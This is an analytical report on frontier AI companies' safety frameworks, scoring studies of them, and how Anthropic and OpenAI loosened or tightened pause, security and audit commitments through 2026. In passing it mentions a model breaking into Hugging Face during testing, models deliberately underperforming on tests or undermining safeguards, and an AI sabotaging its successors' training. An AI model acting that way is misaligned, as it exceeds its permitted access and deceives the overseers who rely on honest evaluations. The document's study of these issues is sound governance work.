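Collier classifies evidence by how much it can prove. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. If the new pharmacy clause saved no money and brought no other commercial benefit, the charge of self-serving tailoring would fail such a test. A smoking gun confirms an explanation, but its absence does little to refute it. A memo in which a manager calculates the cost of the outside pharmacist and proposes deleting the clause to save that money would come close. Suspicious timing is usually a straw in the wind, Collier's term for evidence that makes an explanation slightly more likely.

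Internal memos about why a company changed its framework are the most direct evidence of motive, and may also show what the company would have done under the old text. Courts can force companies to hand them over, and whistleblowers sometimes leak them. But a memo or email records one person's view, and the people who approved the change may have had other reasons. Lawyers and whistleblowers choose which documents to publicise, and outsiders rarely see files from companies that nobody has sued, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often companies weaken commitments for commercial reasons. Finding no memo proves little, particularly if managers know that a court might read what they write.

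Proof of a commercial motive does not show whether the risk rose. For the pharmacy chain, investigators could count the dangerous answers that reached customers before and after the change, allowing for any change in the questions customers asked. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way, but independent testers could attack a frontier model under the old and new safeguards and compare how often they got dangerous help. This would measure protection only against the attacks they tried.

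### Companies with more to break

Suppose one developer makes 40 precise promises and breaks four, while another makes five promises so vague that nobody can prove a breach. A count of violations would make the first developer look worse, even though it kept 36 promises that outsiders could check. Researchers should report how many promises were specific enough to test and which important promises a company never made.

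Strict clauses also have more points to lose. Coder A gave the old pharmacy clause 9 out of 10 points, so a revision could add at most one point but remove up to nine. Even if companies revised their clauses at random, strict clauses would tend to lose points and weak ones would tend to gain them. Comparing companies with similar starting scores reduces this problem.

Openness can also bias the evidence. A developer that publishes revisions with the changes marked, as Anthropic often does, makes it easy to find where it weakened a commitment. If critics examine only the changes that companies disclose, the most open companies will attract the most criticism, and the others will have a reason to disclose less.

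### What would count against the thesis

Critics who claim that tailoring weakens a commitment should say in advance what evidence would change their minds. If they attribute every loosened commitment to greed and every costly pause to publicity, their claim can't be tested.

Costly compliance would be strong evidence against the claim that tailoring weakens a commitment. Suppose a developer finds that its new model has crossed a threshold in its framework, and holds the model back for four months while a rival sells something similar. This counts only if the framework caused the delay, and not if a chip shortage or a government order would have stopped the launch anyway. One such case would show that a framework can bind a company even when complying is costly, but it would take several to show that this is normal.

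If commercial interest drives most revisions, companies should rarely add expensive duties while rivals are catching up, so such additions would also be evidence against that explanation. The duties would have to mainly protect other people. Better protection for a company's own model weights would therefore be weak evidence. A stricter rule for a danger that no current model poses would also be weak evidence until a model came close to posing it.

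Finally, if a developer drops a category of risk and independent specialists who have seen the test results agree with the decision, the exclusion looks like sensible tailoring. But reviewers don't always agree. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's changes to its framework in April 2025 split safety experts, while reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised several developers' weaker pause pledges as a "moving goalpost". A company can almost always find someone to praise a revision, so an endorsement is stronger evidence if somebody else picked the reviewers beforehand and published the dissenting opinions too.

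## How much do developers' own frameworks commit them to?

Two frameworks can cover the same subjects and still bind their companies very differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the subjects, recording which of nine elements each of the twelve published frameworks contains. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and nine state when or how often they will evaluate their models. Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Naver's and NVIDIA's contain five each, and Cohere's contains four.

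An element counts as present even if the company has worded it weakly. Naver commits to evaluating its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grows sixfold, so anyone who knew the dates of its tests could tell whether it had missed one. By contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework says that its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". DeepMind decides whether an update is necessary and isn't required to make one, so it can't breach this commitment.

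A firmly worded commitment can still leave the developer discretion. Meta promises that "we will stop development" of a model if it can't mitigate a critical risk, but its own staff would judge whether that point had been reached. xAI left itself more room, writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk was "material and unjustifiable". On the scale used for the pharmacy chain's clauses, Meta's promise would score well for consequences and badly for precision, while xAI's would score badly for both.

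### Scoring the twelve texts

In a December 2025 study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to score how much each company had promised. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Within each dimension, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

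A company got 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject, 50% if it addressed the subject moderately but left important gaps, and 100% if its text was exemplary. The intermediate scores were 10, 25, 75 and 90%. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores. Because the reviewers were checking existing scores, their agreement is weaker evidence of a clear rubric than agreement between two coders who hadn't seen each other's scores would be. But the team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

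Anthropic scored highest, with 34% of the available points, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. All six companies whose frameworks contain every element on METR's list finished in the top half, but none of them got much more than a third of the points.

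Which company ranks first depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads because it scored 49% on governance, compared with OpenAI's 35%. If governance had counted half as much as each of the other dimensions, OpenAI would have led 33% to 32%.

The companies scored lowest on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. Nine of the twelve scored 0%, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because developers mostly described research they hoped to do.

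Companies did almost as poorly at defining their risk tolerance. All scored below 25%, and none stated it as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would find unacceptable. Its definition is compatible with a yearly limit of either 1% or 0.001%.

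The frameworks also had governance gaps that are harder to excuse. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive post dedicated to risk, and only G42 had a formal management-level risk committee. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

Some of the scores are too coarse to separate a firm promise from a hedged one. Meta and xAI both got 50% on the criterion about halting development when safeguards fall short, the highest score of any company. Stelling and colleagues described xAI's commitment as heavily hedged, and METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development.

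### Is aviation a fair standard for AI?

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer first sets a risk tolerance. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a measure of protection, such as the share of harmful requests its filters stop. When the danger measure passes a threshold, the protection measure must reach a threshold of its own.

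Any two of a model's risk without safeguards, the strength of its safeguards and the risk that remains determine the third. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with building a weapon, and its full help would let one in 10,000 of them succeed. Without filters, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. A developer that tolerates no more than 0.001 a year needs filters that stop 99% of the requests. If its next model would let one in 1,000 succeed, the filters have to stop 99.9%. A developer that has never set a tolerance can't work out either percentage, so it can call almost any filter sufficient. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse.

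The US Federal Aviation Administration allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a limit because they have decades of records on how aircraft and their parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted weapons, and the one in 10,000 figure above is invented. A developer forced to publish a number might make one up, and the false precision could be worse than an honestly vague word like "meaningful". Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" and accept that good AI risk management may require methods that don't exist yet.

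Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the limit on risk through democratic processes, as they do in aviation. They therefore mark companies down for not doing a job that other industries leave to the government. But since developers already set a tolerance implicitly, they would rather have it in writing until a regulator takes over. For now, they would accept a tolerance expressed as a harmful scenario with a rough probability, such as a 10% yearly chance that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

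The comparison with aviation matters less when companies are judged against one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise far more by adopting commitments that others have already made, although a commitment that suits one company may not suit another.

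This imaginary framework would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. The objection about aviation is most convincing for the second score, because even the best texts are weak there and the science may be missing. It does little to explain why so few companies have promised an internal audit, which banks have long had.

SaferAI has some stake in the results. Several of the researchers who scored the frameworks also helped write the criteria, and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The team disclosed both connections. G42 may have scored well only because it knew what the examiners wanted, but it would also be expected to score well if the criteria were useful advice.

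### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The summer edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including test results, whistleblower protection and research. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and five of the companies answered its survey. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

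One of the six domains is safety frameworks. The table shows the grades for that domain next to the SaferAI study's scores for the five companies that have published a framework and appear in both assessments.

| Developer | Version scored by Stelling and colleagues | Score | Latest version before the Index reviewers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 34% | Version 3.2 | B- |
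| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 33% | Same version | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 20% | Version 3.1 | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 21% | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | C- |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | 16% | Same version | D |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had replaced the documents in the SaferAI study by the end of April 2026. METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, also predates those changes. Anthropic had replaced version 3.2 by 8 July, so the newer study no longer describes the company's current policy either. Readers can't tell from the table whether any framework improved, because the graders, scales and evidence changed along with the texts.

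The other four companies had no published framework. Reviewers still gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-, partly because both companies had dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The reviewers therefore rated xAI's published framework as only slightly better than having none.

The reviewers gave three main reasons for the low grades. First, few thresholds are numerical, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Meta uses benchmark scores as thresholds for some cyber risks but discloses none for chemical and biological risks. xAI has some numerical thresholds, but the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI names no person or body that has to act on them. xAI also argues that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

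The second complaint was about independent audits. Anthropic promises an outside review roughly once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a risk report without judging whether its conclusion was right, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can approve the retailer's process without approving its hiring tool. OpenAI requires independent audits of its security controls for models that reach "High". The institute found no provision for audits in Google DeepMind's, Meta's or xAI's frameworks.

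Finally, the reviewers examined who could stop a release. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. Meta names its Chief AI Officer but gives its board no stated power over deployment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, but a board committee oversees their decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI scored 90% on board oversight in the SaferAI study because of this provision.

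The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can take safety seriously and still oppose such a ban. The indicator belongs to the domain on information sharing, so it should not affect the grades for safety frameworks. If all domains counted equally, and all indicators within each domain did too, this indicator would make up only a sixtieth of the overall grade.

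But the reviewers chose their own weights, and not all of them graded every domain. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic's B- could mean that every reviewer gave its framework about a B-, or that an A- and a C- averaged out to the same grade. Unlike SaferAI, the institute published only some of the reasoning behind the grades.

The two rankings are similar, with only Meta and Google DeepMind changing places. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would provide, because the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. If both studies overlooked something important about a framework, they probably did so for the same reason.

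### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, which is the right evidence for what a company has promised but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer that ignored its long, detailed framework would score higher than a careful developer with a short one. This choice of evidence affected the ranking. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind because it described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release more fully, while DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts things like safety research, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

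Length and detail can also raise a score where a company has its own reasons to be thorough. Amazon got 74% for its measures to protect model weights, which it described over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. No company got more than 40% for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that security teams could borrow from established cybersecurity practice. But developers also have a stronger commercial reason to guard their weights than to prevent misuse, and the scores fit either explanation.

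How much a low score matters depends on what a framework is for. Vague clauses are useful if it mainly helps staff learn to manage unfamiliar risks, because staff can change course when they discover something, but they are a serious defect if the public is supposed to use it to hold the company to its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks suit internal learning better than public accountability. But companies also publish these documents to reassure people outside, who can do little with a promise to act "as appropriate".

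Nobody yet knows how much a better framework reduces risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes frontier safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations use, but calls their effectiveness "uncertain". It cites a lack of evidence on how far companies meet their voluntary commitments, what prevents them from doing so, and how they fit the frameworks into the rest of their risk management. Comparing high-scoring companies with low-scoring ones would not show how well the frameworks work either, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which wrote the two highest-scoring frameworks, also build some of the most capable models. They could therefore cause more harm than Cohere or Naver even if their frameworks worked well.

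## Have developers weakened their frameworks over time?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all replaced their first frameworks, and outside reviewers say that all four have weakened their promises to pause. The newer versions also add duties, mostly to test, report and explain. Anthropic's changes are the best documented. It revised its policy four times between September 2023 and February 2026, and version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the changes.

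### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level of protection, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide that protection in time. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

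Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, released in October 2024, kept the pause commitment but loosened several rules around it. Anthropic now had to repeat its full tests after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, rather than three. Instead of keeping a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its current models and a threshold, it would informally estimate the effects of further scaling. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically, but would lead to more testing and faster preparation.

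Anthropic said that the three-month interval had led staff to test often rather than well, and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer. Both reasons are believable, but outsiders can't easily tell when an informal estimate is wrong, whereas they could in principle have checked whether Anthropic had kept a sixfold buffer.

The same revision made other parts of the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. It also began to require reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, with internal critics and outside experts commenting on the assessments.

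Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes but dropped its promise to define tests one level ahead, saying dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that risk.

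Anthropic began using the ASL-3 protections that same month. It looks bad when a company narrows a standard just before it has to meet it, but staff who are about to apply a standard are also likely to notice which parts serve no purpose. Readers can't tell from the log which reason explains the change.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The earlier versions were, in Anthropic's words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund found that the new version, 3.0, dropped this language. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

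Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to stronger security. It had promised to protect the weights of its more capable future models at roughly level 4 on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 4 is meant to stop state-backed thieves. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends level 4 for the whole industry but promises only to maintain its own ASL-3 protections and pursue research on better security.

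Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research. Version 2.2 had two. The lower one applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and it required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The higher one applied to a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, for a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, which is how Anthropic had previously measured the higher threshold.

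Suppose a model could replace every junior researcher but would make progress only 50% faster. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to give the public a safety argument. Under version 3.0, the model would not meet the threshold, which is progress that is 100% faster, though Anthropic would still have to discuss the model in its regular reports if the company released it. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements, but doesn't explain why it removed the one it had.

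Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no reason in either the policy or the announcement. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic. In their place, Anthropic added a category for sabotage, such as an AI system inside a company tampering with how its successors are trained.

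The log entry for version 2.0 describes eleven changes, while the entry for version 3.0, by far the largest revision, has only two sentences and a link to Anthropic's explanation.

### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. The company must assess the overall danger, explain whether the benefits justify it, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if its contribution looks small next to that of competitors' models. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions in this structured way.

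In a second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists public goals. One is to build an internal method of attacking its safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress and that the goals are not "hard commitments". It promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because the company fell short.

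Anthropic has added outside review, but it must arrange a full review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that passes the new AI research threshold) and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leaders or oversight bodies decide whether each condition applies. None of its models required such a review in February 2026, though Anthropic said it was already running trials.

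When a review takes place, the reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements. But they have up to 30 days to comment, and Anthropic's board can consider the report without waiting for their comments, so their objections could arrive after the decision.

### Three versions of Anthropic's competitor clause

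Anthropic's framework has always had some exception for what rivals do. The 2023 exception would have covered few ordinary competitors. It let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it, and AI could help with the defence.

The second version was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protection. The company said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. A catastrophe no longer had to be near, and a forecast about a competitor was enough. The changelog for version 2.0 doesn't mention this change.

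Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework includes promises to delay that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay its own model until it matches their protection.

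The third promise has no such high bar. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and four rivals all have highly capable models. Three of the rivals can show that theirs are safe, and the fourth can't. Anthropic's first promise to delay doesn't apply because it has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival can't show that its model is safe. This situation is likely, since the more companies reach the frontier, the less likely it is that all of them will be careful.

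The second version's exception would probably have covered this case too, so the practical difference is smaller than it looks. Anthropic has also made it harder to use the excuse unnoticed. If it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation.

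### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, as with the biological risks that led it to activate ASL-3, and this left it with a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND describes its security level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

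These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

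Critics object that Anthropic gained trust by making a promise, then withdrew the promise before it became expensive to keep. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him that the framework was binding. Others have replied that the exception for rivals always made the pause conditional. Williams and Freund agree, but add that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

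Anthropic's own description of its earlier commitment supports the critics. In the introduction to version 3.0, it writes that it had committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is hard to reconcile with a clause that let it lower its safeguards because of those developers. Either the clause mattered and Anthropic overstated its old promise, or the promise was about as firm as people thought. In both cases, people who believed in the pause were relying on the company's own account of it.

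Anthropic can fairly answer that it always called the policy a living document. That was good warning that test intervals and security details would change. It is a less convincing defense for withdrawing the promise to pause, since a company makes such a promise early so that it will still hold when keeping it becomes unattractive. "Withdrew" is more accurate than "broke" because the charge is that Anthropic changed the rule, not that it released a model in violation of it, though the distinction may offer little comfort to someone who had relied on the rule.

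Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third because they value honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow. They also value the Risk Reports, especially on internal models, and think the Roadmap's concrete goals are a better guide to what Anthropic will do than the undefined ASL-4 was. Existing safeguards stay in place, and the promise to copy better ones could encourage other companies to improve.

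Williams and Freund also have substantial worries about the rewrite. They expect that dropping the pause commitment will make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding comparable reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund think it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a set capability level. They leave open whether the rewrite will do good overall, because that depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies respond.

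They are less troubled by the removal of the pause commitment than many critics, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they are right, the rewrite reduced public protection less than the change in wording suggests, but it also means Anthropic had been promising more than it would deliver.

Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by July 2026, so the February wording isn't necessarily the wording in force.

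### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) initially set firm limits on deploying and developing models. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could deploy a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

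Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI may now deploy a model with "High" capability once it decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it can also decide the conditions for resuming development.

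It is debatable whether the new deployment rule is looser. OpenAI used to measure the remaining risk by repeating its tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now considers flawed. The objection is reasonable, because a jailbreak might still work on a model that refuses every test question. But the old method could give a model a failing rating, whereas the new one depends more on the judgement of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership.

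Some thresholds moved in OpenAI's favour and at least one moved against it. In 2023 a model was critical if it let anyone create a known biological threat. In 2025 the nearest equivalent, helping a novice to create one, counts only as "High". For cyberattacks, the change went the other way. A model used to be critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", and it now only has to do so in many well-protected critical systems. (An alternative test, on planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, stayed much the same.)

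OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. In 2023 it had warned that a highly persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections". Sixteen months later it argued that such risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It said it would handle them through other policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Goldman and Kahn (2025) made this change the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new research category, partly because it can't study them fully without classified information.

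OpenAI also changed its accountability rules. It had promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, though it chose how often. It now promises to work with outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". It also replaced yearly safety drills, in which staff were to practise for emergencies, with continuous testing. It no longer promises to repeat its evaluations whenever a model's effective computing power doubles.

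In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz correctly warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete. The list has twelve entries, including ones on the drills and persuasion, but it doesn't mention the weaker promise on audits or the removal of the testing interval. However, OpenAI described the entries only as "key changes".

Other additions made the framework more demanding. OpenAI began to require separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and regular outside security audits for models at the "High" level. It also started to study whether models deliberately underperform on tests or undermine their safeguards.

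Unlike the 2023 version, the 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause is closer to conditional cooperation than Anthropic's second version was, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted and can't lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI could accept weaker protection because of a competitor without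 invoking the clause or announcing it.

OpenAI announced a further revision of its framework on 18 August 2026, after one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) called this a rewrite.

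So far, the rules seem to be getting stricter. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involves tools and its more capable models. This adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Until it publishes one, it can change the new rules more easily than a formal framework, and outsiders can't compare the old and new frameworks clause by clause.

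Version 2 also gives OpenAI more freedom over its organisation. The 2023 framework assigned research, testing and a monthly report to a dedicated Preparedness team. The 2025 text assigns no duties to such a team, so OpenAI could disband it without changing the framework. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done so in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

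### Google DeepMind and Meta

The claim that Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their frameworks relies mainly on the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers concluded that both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

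The reviewers' verdict fits Anthropic's record well. It fits OpenAI's less well, since OpenAI still has a rule to halt development, though the rule is now easier to avoid. For the other two companies, Axios reports the conclusion without quoting the clauses. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in these two companies' frameworks, and both companies had published new versions by the end of April 2026. Those versions may have weakened the conditions, or the reviewers may have objected to wording that was already weak, since METR also counted weak promises.

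The panel included prominent researchers who are deeply worried about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They are well informed but perhaps inclined to read a revision harshly. Still, they didn't think everything had got worse. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking, though that also covers matters outside the frameworks. Without the wording to check it against, the claim about DeepMind and Meta is best treated as an informed judgement, less certain than the one about Anthropic.

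### The main changes side by side

| Clause | Before | After | Direction | Reason given | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rivals (2024) | Exception for an extreme emergency | Exception if a rival nears a threshold without equal safeguards | Looser | None in the log | Other developers had adopted similar frameworks |
| Anthropic, test interval (2024) | Three months of improvements | Six months | Looser, perhaps with better tests | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Testing methods were changing quickly |
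| Anthropic, insiders (2025) | ASL-3 excluded only state-backed insiders | Excludes all sophisticated insiders | Looser | Insider theft adds little to the main risk | Anthropic activated ASL-3 that month |
| Anthropic, pause (2026) | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Looser | One company can't contain the risk alone | Models were approaching higher thresholds |
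| Anthropic, security (2026) | Protection against state-backed theft | Recommendation for the industry | Looser | Too hard for one company | Washington favoured competitiveness |
| Anthropic, AI research (2026) | Duty begins when a model replaces junior researchers | Begins when it doubles the pace of progress | Looser | None for dropping the lower threshold | Leaders expected models to cross thresholds within about two years |
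| Anthropic, reporting (2026) | Reports on individual models | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in narrow cases | Tighter | Earlier reports had proved useful | California and the EU had introduced transparency rules |
| OpenAI, deployment (2025) | Risk rated medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | Disputed | Old method was flawed | OpenAI was releasing models more often |
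| OpenAI, rivals (2025) | No clause | May lower safeguards under three conditions | Looser | Rivals can raise the baseline risk | More companies were building frontier models |
| OpenAI, persuasion (2025) | Limits on deployment | Outside the framework | Looser | Doesn't fit definition of severe harm | OpenAI kept separate rules on political use |
| OpenAI, audits (2025) | Independent audits of evaluations | Outside testing if warranted and feasible | Looser | None in the log | Press reports of shorter safety reviews |
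| OpenAI, critical cyber ability (2025) | Exploits across all software | Exploits in many well-protected systems | Tighter | None in the log | OpenAI expected more capable models soon |
| DeepMind and Meta, pause | Conditions for halting | Weaker or gone, according to the Index reviewers | Reported looser | Axios gives none | Both published new versions by April 2026 |

Anthropic has clearly loosened its clauses on pausing, security and AI research, and OpenAI has clearly loosened its own on rivals, persuasion and audits. People can reasonably disagree about OpenAI's deployment rule and about whether Anthropic's new reports make up for the lost pause commitment. If Anthropic would never have paused anyway, losing the commitment matters little and the reports add a regular account of the company's risks, but the loss is much greater if the threat of a pause was forcing Anthropic to build safeguards.

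The texts don't show whether commercial interest drove the changes. Anthropic says it dropped duties it couldn't carry out alone without falling behind, but a company that only wanted to protect its sales would have dropped the same ones. Under either explanation, the added duties should be less burdensome than the removed ones, and they mostly are. If Anthropic fell behind, it would lose customers and, by its own account, its ability to do safety research, so even its leaders might struggle to say which concern mattered more.

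OpenAI's motives are similarly mixed. It wrote that it needed automated tests to keep up with frequent releases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews, and its head of preparedness said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Faster testing helps a company sell models sooner, but it can also let staff test more versions.

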